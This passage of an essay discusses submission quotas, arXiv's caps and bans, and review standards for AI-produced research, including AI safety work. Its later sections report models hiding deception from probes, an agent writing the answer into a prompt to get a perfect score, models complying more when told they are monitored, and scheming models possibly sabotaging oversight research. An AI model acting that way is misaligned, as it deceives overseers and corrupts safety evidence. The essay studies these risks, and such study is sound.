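The formula comes from *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026), which explains why simpler rules treat co-authors badly. Many organisations set a fixed quota. VLDB, a database conference, allows each author twelve papers a year. Once a senior researcher with many projects reaches the limit, a student in the group may be unable to submit their only paper. Dividing each paper's count toward the limit equally among its authors would help the student, but it would also reward people for adding names.

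Shah proposes a compromise based on a model of how readers divide credit among coauthors. Other researchers have tested the model against surveys. It gives the lead author of a paper with *a* authors a share of 1/*H*ₐ, where *H*ₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*. If the paper also counts as 1/*H*ₐ of a submission toward each author's limit, a lead author who adds names can submit more papers but earns proportionately less credit for each, so padding the author list doesn't increase their total credit.

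TMLR uses a more generous version, in which each author starts the year with 2 units and a paper costs each of its *a* authors

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

units. Setting *p* to 1 gives the cost in the previous paragraph, and setting it to 0 divides the cost equally. TMLR's limits of two solo papers and nine nine-author papers imply a *p* of about 0.54:

| Authors on every paper | Share of annual budget per paper | Papers allowed per year |
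|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 3 |
| 3 | 22% | 4 |
| 5 | 16% | 6 |
| 9 | 11% | 9 |

Shah acknowledges that padding author lists can earn a researcher more credit when *p* is below 1. In the credit model, two solo papers earn 2 units of credit, while leading nine papers with eight extra names on each earns about 3.2. But the extra authors also use up their submission budgets. Nine people could submit 18 solo papers a year between them, but only nine papers if they all put their names on every one. Padding therefore works best for someone whose friends have no papers of their own to submit.

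The quota is strictest for solo papers, the category that also grew fastest at the interpretability workshop. Some of the people it restricts will be careful researchers who can now do a whole project alone because an agent writes the code. They can double their allowance by reviewing for the journal, which at least gives it more reviewers.

### ICLR's limits for 2027

ICLR set two limits for 2027. A person may be an author on at most 20 submissions, and may submit at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The second limit mainly affects newcomers, whom the chairs define as people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field.

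In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author on the list of reviewers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the list. Still, the chairs describe many papers in the group as excellent. Based on these figures, ICLR probably accepted several hundred papers from this group that year.

About 40% of the no-reviewer papers, or about 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted more than one such paper. The rule lets each author keep one, so it would have removed less than 8% of submissions in 2026, and perhaps only about 4% if most of these authors had two.

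The limit of 20 papers per author would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026. None of those affected had more than 20 papers accepted, and many had acceptance rates well below average. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers and think they could have justified a much lower number. They chose 20 because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisors expect to be named on.

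The chairs admit that the rule on newcomers gives qualified reviewers an incentive to sell or trade "gift authorships", in which they are listed on papers they had no part in. The limit of 20 is partly meant to prevent this on a large scale, but a reviewer with three papers of their own could still be added to 17 others. ICLR is watching for such arrangements and asks people to report them. Detecting them will be difficult, because everyone who knows about a gift authorship has usually benefited from it.

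Despite both limits, submissions to ICLR grew by almost 90%, from about 19,500 for 2026 to more than 36,000 for 2027. They might have grown more without the limits. But a limit on each author doesn't limit the number of authors, so thousands of newcomers submitting one paper each can still overwhelm reviewers.

Venues also have to decide which papers to reject when an author exceeds the limit. Several conferences go by submission number, which Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, say discards papers needlessly. If two authors are each one paper over the limit and share a paper, rejecting that paper brings both within the limit, whereas rejecting each author's latest submission could remove two papers. Using 11 years of ICLR data, Li, Song and Zhang found that choosing better which papers to reject could avoid up to 19% of the rejections.

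### arXiv's monthly cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Until then, moderators had imposed limits only on people who submitted far more than seemed practical. Boboris explains that AI tools have made it unclear what a practical limit is.

The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that a paper mill, a business that produces and sells bogus papers, could do the same. arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. TMLR's quota doesn't have this loophole because it counts each paper against every author.

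Avasthi's main objection is that the cap slows down productive, honest researchers. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a scientist can now move from one result to the next in days, and the people who work fastest will reach the limit first. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work will also reach it, as will a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the cap, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

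Avasthi also argues that the cap is poorly targeted because it applies equally to everyone in every field. According to arXiv, a fairly small proportion of authors causes most of the strain, and submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories doubled.

arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi replies that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it. In a statement quoted by Gault, Thomas Dietterich of arXiv argues that the lack of a limit also hurt honest authors, because the flood of weak papers could delay theirs by days or weeks.

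Both have a point, but much of the harm Avasthi describes comes from setting the limit by the month. Two papers a month is 24 a year, and few researchers write that many. An annual limit of 24 would let the laboratory post its three papers together and the student post a whole thesis, and it would still stop anyone from submitting hundreds. However, moderators would be busier in the weeks before conference deadlines, and someone could submit 24 weak papers in January.

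Submissions were about 4% higher in October, the cap's first month, than in September, so there is no early sign that the cap has solved the problem. One month is too short to judge it, especially as authors may have been learning to share out their submissions.

### Limits that depend on an author's record

A venue can treat productive researchers more fairly by considering the quality of their papers. Shah suggests that journals could return some of the quota when they accept a paper. Someone who wrote six sound papers a year could then publish all of them, while someone who submitted six bad ones would use up their quota. JPART, a public administration journal, has a simple rule of this kind. Authors can normally submit three manuscripts a year, but only two if the journal desk-rejects both.

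Other venues charge for extra papers instead of refusing them. Shah cites the 2026 joint meeting of the AI conferences IJCAI and ECAI, which charged $100 per submission but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper there. Such a fee hardly matters to a company laboratory but could matter a great deal to a student in a poor country. ACL Rolling Review assigns extra reviews to authors with several submissions. This increases the number of reviews available as the number of papers grows, but an author who can't judge their own AI-produced papers is unlikely to judge other people's well.

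Avasthi would replace the cap with checks on provenance, meaning where the results came from. Papers with raw data, code and version histories would go through quickly, and papers without them would wait for closer examination. Honest researchers already keep most of this material. But arXiv would have to test at least some of the files for fabrication, a much bigger job than its current light screening.

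### Peer review before posting

arXiv has also restricted whole types of paper. In October 2025, it announced that it would accept reviews, surveys and position papers in computer science only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. It gave the large number of AI-written papers of these types as the reason, but published no figures.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning on papers posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to identify review papers, including surveys and position papers, from their titles and abstracts. They then applied two methods of detecting AI-written text, and both found more of it in the reviews than in other papers. In computer science in 2025, the detector Pangram flagged 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the other papers.

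But Elazar and Antoniak estimate that only about 4,800 AI-written reviews appeared, compared with about 26,800 other AI-written papers. These totals are probably too high because most of the analysis used only abstracts. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them. The proportion was slightly lower for reviews, so other AI-written papers still far outnumbered them.

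The rule also affects some fields much more than others. Reviews make up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but about 2% of those in computer vision.

Elazar and Antoniak's conclusion that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time seems too strong. Reviews were about 8% of computer science papers in 2025 and about 15% of the AI-written ones, so restricting them removes about twice as many AI-written papers as restricting the same number of papers chosen at random. The study could also examine only papers that arXiv had posted, so it can't show how many reviews moderators were already turning away. It does show that the rule doesn't cover most AI-written papers.

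Even where arXiv's rule works, it passes the checking on to conferences and journals, because one of them must now accept a position paper before its author can post it. Submissions to the NeurIPS position-paper track rose by almost 50% in 2026. Nobody has shown that the rule contributed to this increase, but it did give authors another reason to submit.

### Bans for unchecked output

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output.

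Accounts of what happens after the one-year ban differ. Ars Technica (2026) reported in May that banned authors would permanently need peer review before arXiv would host their papers. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement after the ban, and that arXiv may then require peer review, typically for only three papers.

Co-authors are jointly responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. CERN Courier reports that people have sometimes added a whole scientific collaboration to a paper without telling its members. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find that person and impose the main penalty.

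Unlike desk rejection, which affects only one paper, a ban most deters the authors who post the most, which is what overloaded moderators need. Suppose someone posts two unchecked papers a month, the most that arXiv's cap allows, and each has a 5% chance of exposure. If the chances are independent, the probability that arXiv catches at least one of the 24 papers in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, compared with 5% for an author with a single careless paper. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because an author who uses a program to remove invented references and stray notes will remove them from every paper.

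Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suitable tools exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and install and soon become outdated as AI systems change and authors adapt.

A ban can't replace a separate venue, because it applies only when carelessness is obvious. It does, however, let careful authors keep posting AI-produced research to arXiv under the same conditions as everyone else.

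### Names on rejected papers

The interpretability workshop's chairs proposed publishing the authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones. Most conferences publish names only for accepted papers, so an author can submit ten bad papers and only the organisers will know. If the names are published after the decisions, reviewers still judge the papers without knowing who wrote them. The measure takes almost no expert time and doesn't limit how much anyone can submit.

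ICLR has always kept rejected papers public with their authors' names. Its chairs consider the policy especially valuable now, because people who ask a stranger to spend time on their paper should be willing to be associated with it whatever the outcome. At TMLR, rejected papers also stay public, but their authors can stay anonymous.

ICLR's experience suggests that public names deter too few people. Everyone who submitted in 2026 could expect the conference to publish their name, but it still received many papers that looked largely machine-written, as well as the 95 that shared a ready-made AI-use statement. There might have been more such papers without the policy, but nobody has made that comparison.

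The threat of being named publicly deters people with a reputation to protect, such as a professor whose colleagues might look up the list, and it might also deter a student applying for jobs. It has little effect on someone outside the field who wants one acceptance for a CV and expects nobody to search for the failures. In the earlier model of an author's choice of venue, public names raise the penalty *P* for careful authors who fear embarrassment but hardly change it for careless ones.

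Publishing the names could also discourage good work. Reviewers often disagree, so excellent papers regularly get rejected, and a junior author may avoid submitting an unusual idea if a rejection will stay online. Readers who count rejections could easily blame someone for a namesake's slop. Elazar and Antoniak found errors in nine of the 20 author records they checked in OpenAlex, a public database of research, mostly because the database had merged people with similar names.

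### Making authors choose

A submission limit forces authors to decide which of their papers deserve a reviewer's time. Shah cites some evidence that they can judge this well, although co-authors don't always agree on which of their joint papers is best. In 2026, ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them and alerted area chairs when the ranking differed greatly from the reviewers' scores.

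Submission limits could also give a separate venue papers it would otherwise struggle to attract. Suppose a researcher has five heavily AI-made papers and the mainstream venue allows each author only two submissions a year. The researcher can send the other three to the separate venue, which leaves mainstream reviewers with three fewer papers to read. But authors will usually send the separate venue the papers they think least of, and it will find it hard to earn a good reputation with those.

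The two venues could avoid this by sharing a quota and charging according to the expert time that each paper takes. Say an author has 2 units a year, a mainstream submission costs 1 unit, and a submission to the separate venue costs 0.2 because programs do most of the checking there. In the earlier example, a mainstream submission was worth 1.3 to the author and one to the separate venue 0.5. Assuming that all of an author's papers are equally good, the best use of the quota depends on how many there are:

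| Papers available | Mainstream submissions | Separate submissions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |

People who write two or three papers a year carry on as before. Those who write four or more do better by moving most or all of their work to the separate venue. However, the share of the quota each paper uses has to reflect the work of checking it. If ten papers at the separate venue each needed as much expert time as a mainstream submission, the quota would have encouraged the author to use five times as much of that time as two mainstream papers would need.

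Careless authors would still prefer mainstream venues. In the earlier example, an unchecked paper was worth 1.45 at a mainstream venue and 0.1 at a separate venue that checked its submissions properly. Even though a submission to the separate venue would use less quota, it would give such an author only 0.5 per unit of quota. But the quota would let a careless author with ten papers send only two of them to mainstream reviewers, instead of all ten.

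## Whether AI safety research should be judged differently

The remedies so far apply to papers on any topic. But the reader who suggested separate venues had AI safety research in mind, and half of the argument was that AI-accelerated safety work might be useful right now. If it is, rules that suit the rest of machine learning could be too slow or too strict for it.

### The case from urgency

Alignment research, a large part of AI safety, is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Nobody knows how much work that will take. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a little human labour might be enough, but he doesn't want to rely on that. If alignment takes a lot of labour, that labour may be needed quickly. He points out that "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them", and AI agents may be the only other source.

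AI agents can already do some safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. They gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers.

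At a workshop in July 2026, summarised in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Alan Chan of the research group GovAI said that automating AI research adds labour, so new capabilities could arrive faster than safety researchers and policymakers can absorb them. He didn't predict that this would happen, but said the field has almost no way to tell whether safety work is keeping pace, so that work could fall behind without anyone noticing.

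Peer review is slow compared with the release of new models. If a study of the Claude Opus model that Anthropic released in February 2026 had spent seven months in review, four newer versions would have come out before the study did. Companies don't wait for missing results, so if a conference turns down a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, they may go on releasing models without it. By contrast, little is lost if a good idea for compressing images is published a year late. A venue that takes this difference seriously would accept more flawed papers in order to reject fewer good ones.

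### The case against weaker standards

Safety findings also help people decide whether to release a dangerous system, and a wrong finding can change that decision. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" and lead a company to unintentionally deploy a misaligned system. This could happen even if the agents weren't sabotaging anything. Much of alignment research is hard to supervise because nobody has a clear way to grade the answers, so the people checking an agent's work can easily miss its mistakes.

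Even an accurate paper can mislead. At the same Seoul workshop, Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI described work with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can be good at spotting deception. An obvious use is to penalise a model during training whenever the probe flags deception. Cundy found that increasing this penalty mostly taught the model to hide its deception, either by justifying its cheating or by shifting the activity that the probe reads. At some settings, training against the probe did produce honest work. If a paper reported only the probe's accuracy on an ordinary model, every number could be correct, but a company that then trained against the probe could still end up with a model that deceives it undetected.

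Noam Brown of OpenAI gave another example. The newest models keep improving on some tests as they get more time to reason, so a model that looks harmless when tested with little reasoning time may be well past the threshold for being considered dangerous with more. An agent that ran only the shorter test and reported the result accurately would still give false reassurance.

If a safety paper is never published, a company remains as uncertain as before and, if cautious, may keep its safeguards, whereas a paper that is wrongly reassuring gives it a reason to remove them. The few specialists best able to catch that error would also have to read everything else that a more lenient venue let in.

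### A rule for early release

A simple rule makes it easier to see what urgency changes. Let *p* be the chance that a finding is right, *B* the benefit of using it early if it is, and *H* the harm of relying on it if it is wrong. Releasing it early is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

With *p* = 0.6 and *B* = 10, the left side is 6. If *H* is 10, the right side is 4 and the authors should release the finding. If *H* is 20, the right side is 8 and they should hold it back. The two sides are equal when *H* is 15.

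This compares early release with no release at all. Usually the alternative is to release the finding after review, when some of the benefit remains. If waiting loses a share *w* of the benefit, and review stops a share *c* of the wrong findings, early release is better than waiting if

*pwB* > (1 − *p*)*cH*

The variable *w* represents urgency. In the next table, *p* is still 0.6, *B* is still 10, and review is assumed to stop half of the wrong findings.

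| Benefit lost by waiting | Early release is better if *H* is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 25% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 15 |

Above 50%, the first rule is stricter and the limit stays at 15. So greater urgency makes early release sensible for riskier findings, up to a point.

Accepting weaker evidence lowers *p*, which reduces the expected benefit and raises the expected harm. If *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the limit under the first rule drops from 15 to about 6.7, and the benefit would have to rise from 10 to 22.5 to bring it back to 15. Urgency might raise the benefit that much, but it will often raise the harm as well, because people in a hurry act on a result before anyone can correct it. If *B* and *H* both double, the rule gives the same answer. Urgency is therefore a much better reason to release a result sooner than to release one with weaker evidence.

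Researchers need less evidence to report that a safeguard fails than to report that it works. Wrongly reporting a failure may cause a company to waste a month on a replacement, while the opposite mistake may lead it to depend on a safeguard that doesn't work. Repeated false alarms, however, would lead companies to ignore warnings.

Neither formula includes readers' time. A minor finding with *B* = 1 and *H* = 1 is worth 0.2 on average when *p* is 0.6. If specialists lose more than that by reading it instead of doing something else, it does net harm even though it is probably right. Both rules also require an estimate of *p*, and an author who has never opened the agent's code has no good basis for estimating it.

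### Four standards that could change

A safety venue could differ from other venues in how fast it releases papers, how significant they have to be, how strong the evidence has to be, and who reviews them.

Preprint servers already release papers quickly, so waiting for peer review mainly delays expert opinion on a paper rather than its release. Some papers are still held up by arXiv's monthly cap or by its rule on reviews and position papers, which covers a computer science essay about AI risk. A new venue would help with those, but for other papers it would save much time only if it reviewed faster than existing venues.

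Lowering the bar for significance is fairly safe. Conferences tend to reject replications and failed attempts because they aren't new or exciting, yet a safety team may badly need to know that someone has already tried its idea without success. Agents can run such experiments cheaply. A correct but minor result doesn't mislead anyone, so the main drawback is the time people spend finding the papers they need, which good search and labelling can reduce. The release rule is a reason against lowering the bar for correctness, not the bar for significance.

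A venue could also have AI reviewers check papers before release. *Adaptation to AI*, a post by the new Alignment Journal about its plans, describes a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference in which all 22,977 papers sent for full review received a clearly labelled AI review with no score. The reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty and significance. Respondents were self-selected, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Still, a one-day check for technical errors would suit urgent work well, and it would give AI reviewers a much smaller role than they had at Agents4Science.

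### What agents can do when there is a score

The best evidence for automated safety research comes from a paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) tested agents on ten known failures, including sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), deception, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to fix these failures in small open models, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks.

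For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, sent it to a separate evaluator and posted the result where the others could see it. Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

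(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would get 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so an agent gained little by improving on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and the geometric mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

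Chen and colleagues made cheating difficult. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. A method was disqualified if it damaged the model's general abilities. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something different. The system then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't change its reasoning to suit the result.

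The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better almost everywhere in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

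For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports an improvement on deception of 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. The agents scored about the same in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 that didn't.

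The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that the agents had better ideas. By November, the paper's title no longer included the word "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

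### Judging research when there is no score

Somebody had to decide that deception was worth fixing and build tests for it. Agents that set their own research agenda would need to make such choices themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs whose labels they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

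Fable 5's score is barely better than guessing. Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was also the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely.

The test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. The result also fits poorly with *InsightPro*, where GPT-6 Astra's ratings of research ideas agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The two tests differ in format, and neither is large. Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee being right about which research will matter, and it will take years to find out.

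A weak judge makes a large supply of ideas much less useful. If agents write 100 proposals, ten of them worth pursuing, and a judge classifies each one correctly 60% of the time, the judge would approve six good proposals and 36 bad ones, so only 14% of the approved proposals would be worth pursuing. At 77% accuracy, the judge would approve about eight good proposals and 21 bad ones, raising that share to 27%. Choosing between pairs differs somewhat from approving or rejecting single proposals, but in either case, faster agents would mostly add to the bad ideas people have to look through.

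A good score can also be the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. At the Seoul workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described asking a coding agent to improve a prompt for a toy planning problem. The agent got a perfect score by writing the answer into the prompt. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that models sometimes cheat on the score, that the metric can fail to capture the purpose of the task, and that people find the records of such runs hard to read.

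The failures that worry safety researchers most may be the hardest to score. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan found that models comply more with a developer's instructions when told they may be monitored, and that the effect grows with the stated chance of monitoring. Such a model could do well on every benchmark for deception and still deceive people elsewhere.

Carlsmith offers a partial answer in an April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Agents that are good at experiments could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate research, including methods for supervising work they can't fully check. Success on scored problems would gradually make more of the unscored ones tractable. Carlsmith adds that this gets harder if some models are scheming, meaning they deliberately deceive their overseers to pursue their own goals, because they might sabotage the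 research on how to catch them.

A venue needs to treat the two kinds of result differently. It can check a better fix for sycophancy by running the trained model on a hidden test, as Chen and colleagues' evaluator did. It has no such test for an argument that a particular training method will stay safe in much more capable systems, so it has to find an expert with time to think about the argument.

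### Forums

Alignment researchers already have places to publish quickly. The best known are LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a more specialised site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. In a 2018 passage quoted on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to allow much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

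Such forums are fast, but review on them is uneven. The Alignment Journal's editors argue in *Features and policies* that a few popular posts get deep scrutiny while most get little expert attention, and that universities rarely reward the people who provide that scrutiny. If nobody has pointed out an error in an unpopular post, a company reading it can't easily tell whether anyone checked.

In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a policy that people who write with AI help should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post, and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. Pasting in an essay that a model wrote from a prompt will usually not meet the site's standards. The policy sensibly focuses on checking, which most rules about AI's role neglect, but moderators can't see how long an author spent.

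### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal* is meant to combine a forum's speed with proper review. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. Its home page then listed four papers under review, two of which still had no reviewers. Because the page names papers during review, readers can later infer which ones the journal rejected.

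Authors have to post their paper on arXiv or a similar server before submitting it, though the journal's scope announcement exempts types of paper that those servers don't accept. Because the research is already public, the journal's job is to tell readers which papers to believe and read. The journal is also archival, which avoids some of the double reviewing that workshops cause.

Reviewers are paid, which is rare. The editors expected to offer $500 to $2,000 a review. They suggested starting with $100 plus $20 a page, doubling that for an excellent review, and adding $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished in three weeks, would earn $600. One reviewer earns an extra $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The editors consider about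 $3,000 a paper reasonable, given that a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, reviewing the 801 submissions to the interpretability workshop would have cost $2.4 million.

The Alignment Journal's editors plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for what they submit. Their draft policy follows that of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Under The Unjournal's *AI LLM policy*, evaluators have to verify any point an AI tool raises and stand by the whole report as their own judgement. The Alignment Journal's editors may run text detectors, because obviously AI-generated prose currently tends to accompany weak work, but a high score will only prompt an editor to look more closely. They also want AI to find errors that an editor can confirm quickly from a paragraph or two. Reviewers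 would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it didn't steer them.

The journal is much stricter about subject matter than about the use of AI. A paper's main claim must still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappears. The editors will normally reject benchmark papers, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. Agents are currently best at the kind of work that the editors normally reject. Most of the agents' fixes in the August study would fail the journal's test of significance, and so would many papers from the interpretability workshop.

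Some of the objections to the journal come from its founders, who worry that payment could crowd out goodwill, create conflicts of interest or look odd to other academics. Many government researchers can't accept payment at all. In their first announcement, the founders admit that the project could become "a status-chasing bottleneck" or waste researchers' time. Authors also have to give up other outlets for their paper to publish in a journal with no track record. One reader suggested that authors pay a deposit and lose it if reviewers judge the paper to be slop. Jess Riedel, one of the managing editors, expects to reject weak submissions by hand at first and isn't sure how soon the editors will need automated tools. Manual rejection should work for a handful of papers a week, but probably not for hundreds.

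The advisers include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the warning about misleading safety assessments. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that uses heavy automation in alignment research, so he evidently doesn't think the danger is a reason to keep agents out of the field.

### Releasing first and relying later

A compromise would be to release AI-produced safety research immediately but label it provisional. Each paper would come with an AI-use statement, its code and the name of a person responsible for the paper. Experts would review the paper before anyone relied on it.

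The release rule shows why this could work. With *p* = 0.6, *B* = 10 and *H* = 20, early release fails. If the label persuades readers to test the finding instead of building on it, they lose some of the benefit but avoid much more of the harm. If both the benefit and the harm fall to 5, the expected benefit is 3 and the expected harm is 2, so release passes. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether readers heed the label. They may ignore it, since people often build on arXiv papers, which are already provisional in principle.

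No venue can stop a company from acting on a paper it has read. The company itself, or a regulator, would have to insist that an argument for releasing a model rest only on reviewed findings. A venue can help by showing whether anyone outside the project has rerun each paper's code, repeated its experiment on fresh data or reviewed its argument. It could also notify people who had downloaded a paper when someone found a mistake in it.

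Naming a person is useful mainly because somebody has to know how likely the finding is to be right. They should be able to say what they checked and how many methods the agent tried, since the best of 150 attempts deserves less confidence than a single attempt with the same score. Authors could borrow the frozen papers from the August study and post the agent's plan before the experiment starts. A program that breaks a model's safeguards could help attackers, so authors should be able to show such code to reviewers privately instead of publishing it. The Alignment Journal encourages authors to share code but doesn't require it, and asks reviewers to warn readers when the code is missing.

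Experts couldn't review everything, so they would have to start with findings that somebody wanted to use. A company hoping to adopt a new safeguard could pay for the review, as long as the venue chose the reviewers. Papers that nobody wanted to rely on could stay provisional indefinitely without taking up experts' time.

Much of this could happen without a separate venue, because arXiv can release the papers and the Alignment Journal can review the theoretical ones. Empirical results from agents have no such obvious venue. Mirror, an automated journal of AI interpretability, publishes studies that language models planned, carried out and wrote, but when the Alignment Journal's team came across it, one member asked whether anyone got value from it. A more useful venue might specialise in fixes for measurable failures. It could keep a hidden test for each failure, run every submitted method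 on it and publish the scores within days. It would need to limit repeat submissions so that authors couldn't tune their methods to the hidden test. It would also need people to replace the tests as models learned to pass them without becoming safer.
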